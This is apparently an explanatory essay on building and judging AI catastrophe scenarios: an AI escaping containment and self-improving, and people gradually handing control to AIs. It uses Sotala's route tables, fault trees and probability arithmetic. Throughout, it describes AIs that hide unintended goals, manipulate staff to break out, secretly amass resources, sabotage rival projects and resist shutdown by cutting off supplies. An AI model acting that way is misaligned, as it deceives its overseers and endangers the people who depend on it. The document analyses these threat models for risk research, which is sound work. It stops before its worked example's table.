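# Building and judging AI catastrophe scenarios: sudden escape to superintelligence and gradual handover of control

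## The two scenarios and the terms needed to compare them

An AI catastrophe scenario describes, event by event, how artificial intelligence could lead to global harm. AI safety researchers write these scenarios for much the same reason that security engineers imagine break-ins, because a sound plan for doing something right reveals little about how it could go wrong. A scenario links several routes. A route is a way an AI could gain ability, freedom of action or resources, such as breaking out of a laboratory's computers or receiving control of a company from its owners.

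In the escape scenario, an AI breaks out, quickly becomes far more intelligent than any human and takes control. In the handover scenario, people give an AI authority over a corporation, then over more and more of the world, until they cannot take it back. This contrast comes from the end of a book chapter by the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), which also appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). Sotala argued that each scenario needs its own estimate of plausibility and its own safeguards.

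### An AI escapes

1. A laboratory builds an AI that can do most of what its own engineers do. It keeps the AI in containment, on machines with no internet connection, and a small staff reads whatever the AI writes.
2. Training has left the AI with a goal that nobody intended. Its work is good, so nobody finds out.
3. The AI discovers a flaw in the security arrangements, or talks an employee into helping, and copies itself to computers outside.
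4. There it works on its own design. Each version is better than the last at making the next, and within weeks the AI is superintelligent.
5. It gathers money, computing power and influence in secret.
6. Once it expects to win, it acts openly, and people have no means of stopping it.

Containment, or "boxing", means limiting what an AI can communicate with and affect. The technical problem is to make the AI unable to get out but still able to give useful answers. The social problem is that the people in charge must want to keep it in. Sotala treats the tricked employee in step 3 as a technical failure. The social failure is voluntary release, where those in charge decide to let the AI act on its own.

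Step 4 is a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. Even a fast takeoff may follow a long period of gradual development, because the sudden rise begins only when the AI crosses some crucial level of ability. An intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, drives the takeoff in step 4. An AI that can improve AI builds a smarter one, which is better at improving AI, so progress speeds up with each repetition.

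The loop leads to superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a mind that far outperforms human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that those domains include planning and persuasion. A superintelligence would therefore probably foresee an attempt to switch it off and prepare for it. This follows from the definition, which leaves open whether anyone could build such a mind.

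Steps 3 and 4 can also happen in the reverse order. In what Sotala calls the classic takeover, the AI becomes more capable than its programmers while still contained, then escapes. The order determines whether the guards face an AI of about human ability or a superintelligence.

### People hand over control

The handover scenario is easier to picture with a particular firm in mind, say a shipping company.

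1. The company uses an AI to recommend routes and prices. The recommendations are good and profits rise.
2. Managers stop checking them. Checking takes time, and a manager who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong gets the blame.
3. The board puts the AI in charge of the company, with power to sign contracts, spend money and hire.
4. Rivals lose business and turn their own management over to AIs. Banks, utilities and government departments follow.
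5. Upgrades make the AIs more capable, while the people who used to do the work retire without successors. Food, electricity and payments now depend on organisations that AIs run.
6. The AIs' decisions turn against people's interests. Switching them off would cut off supplies that people need to live, and the AIs control enough to prevent it anyway.

This scenario requires neither a break-out nor an intelligence explosion. The AIs can start as narrow systems, each good at only one task. Voluntary release happens in step 3 for competitive reasons, one of several motives that Sotala discusses. People may even know that the arrangement is risky and keep it because they benefit from it.

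### How much power makes a catastrophe

In the last step of the escape scenario, the AI gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a blog summary of the chapter, Sotala defined a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, as enough of an advantage to put human society at catastrophic risk. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it could do serious harm to people's well-being across the world and kill at least ten million of them.

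The lower threshold exists because Bostrom's definition requires world domination, which leaves out some obvious disasters, such as an AI destroying most of humanity and itself in the same attack. Sotala adds the practical point that some defences might stop an AI from gaining a decisive advantage but not a major one. An analyst who looks only for world domination would judge such defences adequate.

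In the handover scenario, AIs would probably reach the two thresholds years apart. At step 5, AIs running a large region's electricity and food supply could plausibly cause ten million deaths, long before any of them controlled the planet. Several AIs could each hold too little power for a decisive advantage and still reach a major one. A catastrophe of that size could also weaken institutions and make planning harder, so that the next AI project to go wrong does more damage.

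### What an AI could do and what it would do

Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe combine two claims, which Sotala separates. The capability claim is that an AI could become able to do serious harm to human well-being. The value claim is that it might act on values that conflict with humanity's and so do great harm. Barrett and Baum had made the same division in 2017 using a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. In their tree, a catastrophe requires both that an AI takes off and gains a decisive strategic advantage and that its actions are unsafe. The research group AI Impacts likewise distinguishes AI systems' superior performance, which lets them take control of the future, from their not wanting what humans want.

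The value claim is about misaligned AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a misaligned system as one that pursues objectives that the party it is supposed to serve did not intend. It distinguishes alignment from control, because strong enough safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control. Usage elsewhere is looser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so alignment research in practice looks at behaviour. A hidden goal behind good behaviour, as in step 2 of the escape scenario, would be the hardest case to detect this way.

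An unintended goal need not be hostile. The usual reason for expecting conflict anyway is instrumental convergence, the idea that acquiring resources and resisting shutdown tend to help an AI achieve almost any goal.

The escape scenario needs both the capability claim and the value claim to hold early and at nearly full strength. The AI must be capable enough to break out, redesign itself and gather resources unseen. The value claim enters at step 2, and every later step depends on it, because an AI with no reason to leave would stay where it was.

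The handover scenario needs a much weaker capability claim at the start. The AI has to be good at running a business, and people supply the rest. The scenario doesn't need the value claim until step 6, because a perfectly aligned AI could take the shipping company through the first five steps just as well. Some writers doubt that even the loss of control requires the value claim. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and that misalignment is only one of the causes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a related view, that human influence erodes through dependency and drift even though no AI seeks power. But people might still be fed in a world they no longer control, so to get from lost control to ten million deaths, the scenario needs either the value claim or some other cause of harm, such as a massive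 malfunction.

Nor are the two claims fully independent, because an AI's values affect how capable it must be before turning on people makes sense. Sotala uses a simple model from Carl Shulman (2010), in which a rational AI attacks if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation)

P is the AI's estimate of the probability that an attack would succeed, and EU is expected utility, meaning how good an outcome is by the AI's own goals. Suppose success is worth 100, failure 0 and continued cooperation 60. The AI then attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If it instead expects people to shut it down soon, so that cooperation is worth only 5, a chance just over 5% is enough. A contained AI that expects deletion might therefore attack early, while an AI whose owners keep giving it more of the economy has good reason to wait.

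### Why one story was not enough

Much of the discussion of AI risk took the escape scenario as its model. In this scenario, the AI has to get out and then become powerful enough to take over, fast enough that nobody notices. The scenario is conjunctive, meaning that it needs every one of its steps, so critics could easily reply by denying one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Steven Pinker advised against building a malevolent, all-powerful computer.

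Sotala conceded that a very specific scenario has many details that could each prove false. But critics who rejected one premise were wrong to then discard the whole analysis.

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a blog series begun in April 2016, Sotala argued that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several paths would be enough, so blocking one would leave the others open. An AI might gain a decisive advantage in a sudden leap, or power might shift to AIs gradually as people automate more of society. The next post (Sotala, 2016) described several ways an AI could gain freedom of action. It could escape, its makers could release it, or it could stay contained while people followed its advice so faithfully that it effectively made the decisions. The later book chapter added more routes and introduced the concept of a major strategic advantage.

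An exchange on the forum LessWrong, under the link to *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, illustrates the argument. A critic pointed out that large software projects fail in ordinary ways: the AI might crash, its memory database might become inconsistent, or it might freeze while choosing an action. The critic called it "highly conjunctive" to suppose that a first break-out would have no such defect. Sotala replied by asking whether the critic was assuming that only one AI would ever try to escape, that its creators would never release it, and that it could not end up in control while still boxed.

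The reply works against anyone who thinks that a flaw in the break-out story eliminates the risk. It does not show that any of the alternatives is likely, and each of them also depends on a series of steps that could fail. Sotala's chapter describes more ways the capability claim could come true but mostly leaves aside the value claim, which every scenario where an AI turns against people depends on. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has said she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. If she is right, neither scenario would lead to its usual ending. Misaligned goals are therefore a common cause, a single condition that makes several scenarios more likely together.

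Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a more careful modern form of the critics' argument as a series of checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down. They could intervene at each point. Swoboda and colleagues reply that critics who rely on the checkpoints after superintelligence is built underestimate what it could do, and that preventing it from being built requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate. No laboratory joined the six-month pause in AI development proposed in a 2023 open letter.

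The handover scenario suggests another weakness, which is that a checkpoint protects people only if someone who reaches it wants to stop. Giving up control of resources and automating the economy are checkpoints on the critics' list, but they are also steps 3 to 5 of the shipping company's story, where people take each step because it is profitable.

The idea that control could be lost by several routes has since become standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers loss of control through AIs that undermine human control, through deliberate release, and through gradual change in the economy, culture and government. The International AI Safety Report, as Uuk and colleagues describe it, separates active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions until oversight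 becomes impractical. The escape scenario involves active loss of control throughout, whereas the handover scenario is passive until its last step.

### The scenarios side by side

| | Escape scenario | Handover scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months after the break-out | Years to decades |
| Source of the AI's power | Its own intelligence, which it raises by redesigning itself | Authority and resources that people give it |
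| Do people consent? | No; the developers try to contain it | Yes to each step, though not to the outcome |
| Number of AIs | Usually one | One at first, then usually many |
| Visibility | Hidden until the AI acts openly | Each step is in the open, but the destination is hard to see |
| Last chance to reverse it | Before the escape, or soon after it, while the AI is still near human ability | Before essential services depend on AIs; no single date |

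The table's entries describe typical cases. An AI and its copies count as one as long as they share the same goals, which is how Sotala counts them. The two scenarios can also mix, since an AI that gained power gradually could later find a way to improve itself very fast.

A catastrophe can be slow without being a handover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which is abrupt, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller AI-caused disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The escape scenario fits the decisive type well. The handover scenario is slow like the accumulative type but does not necessarily involve the same damage, because the AIs may serve people well until late in the process. Someone watching for failing markets and distrusted institutions could therefore miss a handover.

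The last row of the table is the least certain. In the escape scenario, events become irreversible at a fairly definite point, when the AI has copied itself too widely or grown too capable for anyone to shut it down, though people may not notice when this happens. In the handover scenario, reversal gets a little harder with every employee who retires and every service that moves to AI management. At step 5, a government could in principle still order the AIs switched off, but it would have to accept the resulting shortages.

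## Listing the routes and combining them into scenarios

The escape scenario and the handover scenario are two combinations out of a great many. An analyst who wants to find the others, or to check that these two deserve the attention, can build scenarios from a list of parts. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the dimensions, meaning the questions on which scenarios differ, such as how the AI gets free.
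2. List the possible answers, or options, under each dimension.
3. Pick one or more options per dimension.
4. Strike out combinations that make no sense.
5. Put the events of each remaining combination in time order.
6. Write each one as a story, with dates and actors.

Steps 5 and 6 often send the analyst back to step 1, because a story can turn on something that no dimension covers.

### Sotala's list of parts

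In 2018 Sotala published a table with five dimensions. The numbers in brackets count the separate options.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Strategic advantage the AI reaches | (1) Decisive; (2) major |
| Capability threshold for turning against people | Anything from very low to very high |
| Source of capability | Individual takeoff through (1) hardware overhang, (2) speed explosion or (3) intelligence explosion; (4) collective takeoff; crucial capabilities in (5) biological warfare, (6) cyberwarfare, (7) social manipulation or (8) something else; (9) gradual shift in power |
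| Way to autonomy | Escape through (1) social manipulation or (2) technical weakness; voluntary release for (3) economic or competitive, (4) criminal or terrorist, or (5) ethical or philosophical reasons, (6) out of desperation, or from confidence (7) that the AI is too weak to do harm or (8) that its values are good; (9) confined but effectively in control |
| Number of AIs | (1) One; (2) several |

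A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for an advanced AI but nobody knows how to program one. The first working program can then run in thousands or millions of copies. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware and use it to design even faster hardware. In a collective takeoff, many AIs trade with one another and together outgrow humanity, though none could do so alone. An AI with a crucial capability is dangerous without being superintelligent, because it is good enough at one harmful thing to beat the existing defences. An AI that is confined but effectively in control only gives advice, but nobody dares to reject it.

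The capability threshold is how strong an AI must be before turning against people makes sense given its own goals, which is what Shulman's inequality describes. Sotala's chapter lists factors that raise or lower it. The threshold is lower if the AI is threatened with deletion, could hide from retaliation, or has a rival AI that might seize power first. It is higher if the AI cares about people now alive, or if an attack would wreck the power stations it runs on.

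An analyst should therefore let the threshold change during a scenario. Once an AI runs the shipping company and the ports it uses, people can't attack the AI without hurting themselves, and automation has made the AI less dependent on human workers. Both changes make a hostile move safer for the AI, though its growing resources still give it a reason to wait.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose that the threshold is either low or high and that the analyst picks exactly one option per dimension. The number of combinations is then

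2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 648

The total of 648 depends on how finely the analyst divides the options, so it shouldn't be read as a count of separate dangers. If the analyst lists only the main headings, there are four sources of capability instead of nine and three ways to autonomy instead of nine, and the total drops to 96. The total is also not evidence that any of these scenarios will happen.

Picking one option at a time is also unrealistic. As Sotala points out, the sources of capability feed one another. A faster AI finds better algorithms sooner, and a more intelligent one may find ways to run more copies on the same machines. An AI that can manipulate people could recruit helpers with the biological skills it lacks. If the analyst may choose any set of options under the two long dimensions, as long as it contains at least one, each of those dimensions allows 2⁹ − 1 = 511 choices. The total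 becomes

2 × 2 × 511 × 511 × 2 = 2,088,968

The count of 648 leaves out time order, and the same options in a different order can make a different story. The full space is therefore much larger before anyone removes the nonsensical combinations, and how much it shrinks afterwards depends on how they are checked.

### Striking out combinations that make no sense

Tables of this kind have long been used in general morphological analysis, a method that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky founded for problems whose variables are categories rather than quantities. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes the modern version, in which the analyst compares each option with every option under the other dimensions and judges whether the two could exist together. The analyst then discards every combination that contains an impossible pair. In a typical project this removes 90% or even 99%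 of the combinations.

Checking pairs of options takes less work than checking every full combination. If dimension *i* has *vᵢ* options, the number of combinations is the product of all the *vᵢ*, while the number of pairs is only the sum of *vᵢ* × *vⱼ* over every two dimensions. Sotala's table has 201 pairs to judge, which a small group could do in a few days.

Ritchey allows a pair to be rejected if it is self-contradictory, wildly implausible given what we know of the world, or unacceptable on practical or ethical grounds. Rejecting pairs on practical or ethical grounds is useful when planning a rescue service, but not when building a catastrophe scenario, because someone might release a dangerous AI out of desperation even though nobody should.

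Sotala's definitions yield two plain contradictions:

- A collective takeoff cannot involve a single AI. This removes 36 of the 648 combinations.
- In an individual takeoff, one AI comes to dominate humanity completely. That is a decisive advantage, so none of the three kinds of individual takeoff fits with an advantage that is only major. This removes another 108.

That leaves 504 combinations, a cut of about 22%. The cut can be this far below Ritchey's 90% even when the work is careful. Ritchey (2015) observes in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that scenario models of the distant future often keep most of their combinations, because little can be ruled out with confidence.

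Most of the other doubtful pairs deserve Ritchey's middle verdict, "possible, but on the boundary". An AI that turns on people while still weak is unlikely to take over the world, though it might survive the first clash and grow. A gradual shift in power is hard to combine with an escape, because people would not knowingly hand their companies to an escaped AI, but they might do so unknowingly if it traded under a false name.

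Some pairs of options only look contradictory. For example, an AI's makers might release it because they think it is too weak to do harm, and it might then go through an intelligence explosion. These options are compatible because the first describes only what the makers believe, and they could be wrong. Striking out this pair would remove one of the more worrying scenarios from the table.

It is also possible to rule out too many pairs. Ritchey warns beginners against finding incompatibilities everywhere, which they usually do because they mistake an indirect connection for a direct one. For example, the pair "released for economic reasons" and "only one AI" should stay, because a monopolist could release a single AI purely for profit. The pair seems incompatible because economic reasons suggest competition, and competition would mean several AIs.

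Checking pairs also misses conflicts that appear only when three options are combined. Several AIs can jointly hold a decisive advantage after a collective takeoff, several AIs can each have a biological weapon, and one AI with a biological weapon might conceivably gain a decisive advantage. Each pair is possible, but combining all three options gives several rival AIs with biological weapons that all hold complete world domination, which is absurd. Someone still has to read the combinations that pass the pairwise check.

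Ritchey advises groups to write down the reason for every non-obvious verdict as they make it, including verdicts that keep a pair in. A sceptical reader will later want an example of how the two could go together, and by then the group will have forgotten the example it had in mind.

### One AI or many

Whether a scenario has one AI or many depends heavily on everything else in it. Sotala's 2016 blog post *AI risk model* set out the main influences. If takeoff lasts only a few months, the first AI to cross some critical level may dominate before a second one arrives. A long takeoff with fierce competition favours many AIs. Heavy hardware requirements, effective regulation or a secret and unobvious breakthrough would keep the number small for a time. Successful containment would increase the number, because rivals could catch up while the first AIs were confined. Sotala doubted that one group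 could keep a long lead, given how many were competing.

Takeoff speed affects whether one AI or many is more likely, but a fast takeoff with many AIs and a slow takeoff with one are both still possible. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven published stories, which include both combinations. In "Flash economy", by the researcher Andrew Critch, several AIs become superintelligent within months because the new capabilities spread between systems just quickly enough. In a story by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, progress is gradual, but one AI buys more hardware, invests more in improving itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat all the others.

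The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go further. In their simplest model, takeoff speed does not affect the number of AIs at all. Two AIs are under development, and the first will try to disable the second. The result depends on three lengths of time: how long the first AI needs to prepare an attack (AT), how far behind the second AI starts (the lag, LT) and how long the second needs to prepare its defence (DT). A single AI remains if

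AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time cancels out because both AIs need it. If the lag is 30 days and the defence takes 5 days, an attack that takes 20 days succeeds, but one that takes 60 days comes too late and both AIs survive.

This conflicts with Sotala's rule less than it seems to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that both takeoffs last equally long, and they note that AIs which finish takeoff already very advanced would attack and defend faster. If a fast takeoff produces such AIs while the lag between laboratories remains several months, the first AI strikes long before the second is ready. A lead favours a single AI when it is long compared with the time an attack takes, and fast takeoffs may well produce such a lead. The model is also crude in leaving out bargaining and in assuming that an attack always works unless the defence is complete.

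Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that many AIs would be safer than one. If each new AI had a 10% chance of sharing human values and only one survived, humanity would have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survived, about a tenth of them would be on humanity's side, and people might join coalitions with the rest, as small countries do.

Sotala is more doubtful. People might be caught in the crossfire, and anyone who tries to play superintelligent AIs against each other seems likely to be manipulated by them instead. Each extra project also adds a containment system that can fail, and the defenders have to succeed every time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long-lasting wars between AIs could reverse their answer.

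An entry of "several" therefore doesn't give enough information to support any conclusion about danger. The scenario also has to specify whether the AIs share goals and whether they fight. Shared goals affect the count too, since AIs with the same goals count as one.

### Four example scenarios, and where the handover fits

Sotala wrote out four combinations as short stories.

| Story | Advantage | Threshold | Source of capability | Way to autonomy | AIs |
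|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | High | Intelligence explosion | Escape | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | High | Gradual shift in power | Release for economic reasons | Several |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Low | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Several |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | High | Crucial capabilities | Confined but effectively in control | One |

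The classic takeover has the same five entries as the escape scenario because the table doesn't show whether the break-out or the takeoff comes first.

In the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AIs, until so much depends on the AIs that the handover cannot be undone.

In the wars of the desperate AIs, many groups build AIs that are misaligned but not enormously capable. Each AI reasons that its chances are already poor and that waiting would make them worse, because some other prototype may be stronger. Several attack, and although none takes over the world, they do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

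In the last story, Google follows the advice of an AI strategic adviser that never leaves its box, and grows more powerful. The advice becomes more questionable, but by now the company is too strong for society to stop. Hard-to-understand code written by the AI quietly sabotages other AI projects until Google is the dominant world power.

In Sotala's version of the handover scenario, people deliberately build a single AI to run a corporation, and none of these scenarios fully matches that. The gradual takeover has the same motive and source of power, but it involves many AIs across society and ends with a major advantage. The Google story has a single AI, a corporation and world domination, but nobody formally gives the AI authority.

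The shipping company's story begins like the Google story on a small scale and, once the board gives the AI real powers, continues like the gradual takeover. The entries for autonomy, number of AIs and strategic advantage can all change along the way, so the handover scenario passes through several of the 648 combinations rather than fitting just one.

### From a combination to a dated story

The entries have to be combined into a scenario to explain how a catastrophe could happen. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a well-formed scenario starts with the initial hazard and the conditions that must already hold. It then lists the events in causal order, including what people do, marks the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and ends with a specific harm. The handover scenario here follows that form, with invented dates. The hazard is an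 AI with an unintended goal, and the condition is a market in which companies can survive or fail because of small savings.

| Year | Who acts | What happens | Entry in Sotala's table | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shipping company's managers | They follow the AI's advice and no longer check it | Confined but effectively in control | Regular checks by someone with no stake in the savings |
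| 3 | The board | It lets the AI sign contracts, spend money and hire | Release for economic reasons | Shareholders, insurers or company law |
| 5 | Rival shippers, then banks and utilities | They put AIs of their own in charge | Several AIs; gradual shift in power | A limit that binds the whole industry |
| 9 | Governments | They close the last control rooms that people could run by hand | Major advantage | Money to keep trained staff |
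| 12 | The AIs | They cut off food and power to regions that try to remove them; more than ten million people die | Threshold for turning against people | Independent supplies, built years earlier |

Dates help the author find gaps in a scenario. Here, six years pass between the board's decision and the closing of the control rooms, so the author has to explain why nobody who saw the danger managed to act on it. Competition may explain the shippers' inaction, but it is a weaker explanation for governments, which can change the rules for everybody at once.

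An escape story has the opposite difficulty. It needs little explanation of why nobody responds, because nobody has time. But the AI has to find computers, move money and redesign itself within days or weeks, and the story has to give each of those jobs a believable duration.

Naming the actors also makes a scenario easier to check. A claim like "society becomes dependent on AI" is hard to check. If the scenario instead has the port authority dismiss its last human schedulers in Year 9, readers can ask who signed the order and what they thought would happen in a power cut.

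### Other ways to choose the dimensions

Sotala's dimensions concern how an AI becomes strong and free. The table has no entry for the AI's goals or for takeoff speed, which readers have to infer from the source of capability. Clarke and Martin cover both. They compared stories that other people had written and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart: whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and how the AIs are misaligned. The misalignment can be outer, where developers train the AI towards an objective that does not capture what people want, or inner, where the AI picks up some other goal during training.

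If each variable has two values, there are eight cells, and the seven stories fill them unevenly. Three stories share the cell for slow progress, many AIs and outer misalignment. Clarke and Martin separate these three by how far the training objective is from what people want, which suggests that two values were too few. No story fills the cell in which several AIs become superintelligent within months, each with a goal that nobody gave it. That combination is coherent, and someone looking for neglected scenarios might start there.

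Neither set of dimensions can replace the other. Clarke and Martin's variables do not distinguish an AI that breaks out from one that its owners release, which matters a great deal to anyone designing containment. Sotala's do, but they do not distinguish a badly chosen objective from a goal that arose by accident, which someone trying to improve training needs to know.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, classify risks along two dimensions chosen to help with prevention. The first is the AI's level of power, which roughly indicates how much time there is to prepare. The second is whose agency causes the catastrophe: people's, the AI's, that of several interacting parties, or nobody's. This indicates where to aim preventive measures. Combining the dimensions led them to risks they thought others had neglected,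 including terrorists using narrow AI to make biological weapons. They also divide the period around an escape into stages. A "jailed" AI has turned against its makers but has not escaped, and a "hidden" AI has escaped but is still too weak to take over. A jailed AI might cause a disaster in order to get out, which is easy to miss in a scenario that goes straight from confinement to escape.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) proposes seven dimensions for describing a risk, to help organisations manage it. They include whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from an AI's competence or its failure, and whether its causes act linearly or through feedback loops. Chin suggests measures to match many of the answers. For instance, ordinary risk management may be enough for a linear risk, while feedback loops call for methods that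 examine the whole system. The dimensions do not show how a risk would unfold, so Chin maps the step-by-step pathways separately.

A much smaller grid can be enough. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) wanted scenarios for testing whether governments could respond to an AI crisis. For each of four classes of threat, including loss of control, they fixed three yes-or-no questions in advance and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. That makes 2³ = 8 scenarios per class, few enough to work through one by one. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, they preferred the more severe. They aimed to cover as much variety as possible, whether or not each scenario was likely.

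### Three common mistakes

Options overlap when the same event could go under either of two headings. Social manipulation appears twice in Sotala's table, as a way to escape and as a source of capability. Both entries are legitimate, because persuading one guard to open a door differs from swaying an election. But it would be a mistake to treat them as independent, since an AI that can sway an election can surely persuade a guard. Within a single dimension, Ritchey recommends merging neighbouring options that receive the same verdict in every comparison. An option is too broad if the verdict is repeatedly "it depends".

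A table is missing a dimension if two clearly different scenarios have identical entries, as the escape scenario and the classic takeover do. The analyst can also discover a missing dimension while writing a scenario, if the plot depends on a decision that the table doesn't include, such as whether a laboratory shares its breakthrough. A missing option is easier to detect. Ritchey adds "none of the above" for cases that fit no listed option under a dimension, and the analyst can then examine the cases collected there. Sotala's "something else", under crucial capabilities, serves the same purpose.

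The hardest mistake to notice is taking a vivid story for a likely one. The details that make a scenario easy to picture are the ones Sotala calls burdensome. One remedy is to remove each detail in turn and check whether the story still works. The Google story works just as well with another powerful company, so the name is unnecessary. But the story fails if the company's staff can read and understand the adviser's code, so the assumption that they can't belongs in the scenario and needs a defence.

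Vividness can also distort a whole collection of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. Giving one scenario priority can mislead even when the choice is sensible. Pandemic influenza stood at the top of the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but when a pandemic came, the virus spread through people without symptoms, which the plans had not allowed for.

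## Estimating how likely a combined scenario is

Analysts split a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates, so that they don't mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from choosing the steps poorly or forgetting that they affect one another.

### AND steps and OR steps

Suppose a scenario needs two events, A and B. Its probability is

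P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The second factor is conditional, meaning that it is the probability of B in a world where A has already happened. If A and B are instead two ways of reaching the same disaster, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction avoids double-counting worlds in which both happen. If A and B are independent, meaning that learning about one gives no information about the other, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)), which is easier to use when there are many alternatives.

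Some limits on a disaster's probability hold however the events are related. The EA Forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster that needs several conditions is at most as probable as the least probable of them. If any one of several conditions would cause the disaster, it is at least as probable as the most probable condition. Real disasters usually combine both patterns.

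A fault tree is a diagram of how causes combine to produce a disaster, which sits at the top and is called the "top event". An AND gate means that all the causes below it must be present, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. An analyst can use a finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* defines as the smallest combinations of failures that would bring about the top event. In a tree about AI, each minimal cut set outlines one scenario.

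### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it can seize control from humanity. These are its top three layers:

- **Top event:** a superintelligence causes a global catastrophe. This needs both of the following branches.
  - **The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage.** This needs all three conditions:
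    - Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
    - People create a seed AI, meaning one able to start the process.
    - Containment fails.
  - **Its actions are unsafe.** This also needs all three conditions:
    - Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
    - The AI does not make its own goals safe.
    - Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Every gate in these layers is an AND gate, so a catastrophe needs all six conditions. OR gates appear lower down. For example, people could create a seed AI by inventing a new design or by emulating a whole human brain.

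The containment branch covers more than a locked laboratory. Barrett and Baum count any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, including limits on self-improvement and other AIs that police it. They divide the branch into two kinds of failure:

- **Takeoff limits fail.** The AI gets past them in either a fast or a slow takeoff, through more hardware, better hardware or better software.
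- **Containment of the superintelligence fails.** Either its developers use none, or the AI escapes.

Barrett and Baum join the two failures, of takeoff limits and of containment, with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next. Only "and" fits their definition, because no superintelligence exists if the takeoff limits hold, and a superintelligence that stays contained gains no decisive advantage. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50% chance, the scenario has a 25% chance when it requires both (an AND gate) and a 75% chance when either is enough (an OR gate).

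Barrett and Baum drew some gates elsewhere in the tree as "AND/OR?" because they did not know which type was right. One of these joins four safety measures that developers might build in before takeoff, such as safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself. If any one measure is enough, all four must fail before the AI's goals become unsafe. If all four are needed, a single failure is enough. With independent 50% chances of failure, the probability of unsafe goals is about 6% in the first case and about 94% in the second, so learning which gate is right would help far more than refining the four estimates.

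Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought that many of the quantities would need much more research.

Their tree fits the escape scenario well but leaves out most of the handover scenario. It includes voluntary release, in which developers create a superintelligence without containing it, perhaps because they want it to take charge. But the shipping company's AI gains power through contracts and budgets, and the tree has no node for that. It also omits harm short of world domination, which an AI could cause with only a major strategic advantage.

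An analyst could add a handover branch under an OR gate at the top. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, suggest three steps for this branch: people transfer important authority to AI, human influence erodes, and people lose any realistic way of restoring it. They stress that delegation alone does not prove the outcome, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the AI. Each step therefore needs its own evidence.

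Such a branch is harder to draw than one for an escape. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered using fault trees to study AI agents inside an AI company, but decided against them in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. Fault trees trace an accident to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. In the shipping company's story, nothing breaks when the last human scheduler retires. Whoever draws the branch has to choose a measurable threshold, such as when a country could no longer run its ports for a month without AI.

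### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how to estimate the probability that the escape scenario or the handover scenario kills at least ten million people by 2070. Suppose the probability that powerful AIs have misaligned goals is 0.3. Each figure in the table is conditional on the AIs having misaligned goals and on the earlier steps in its column having happened.

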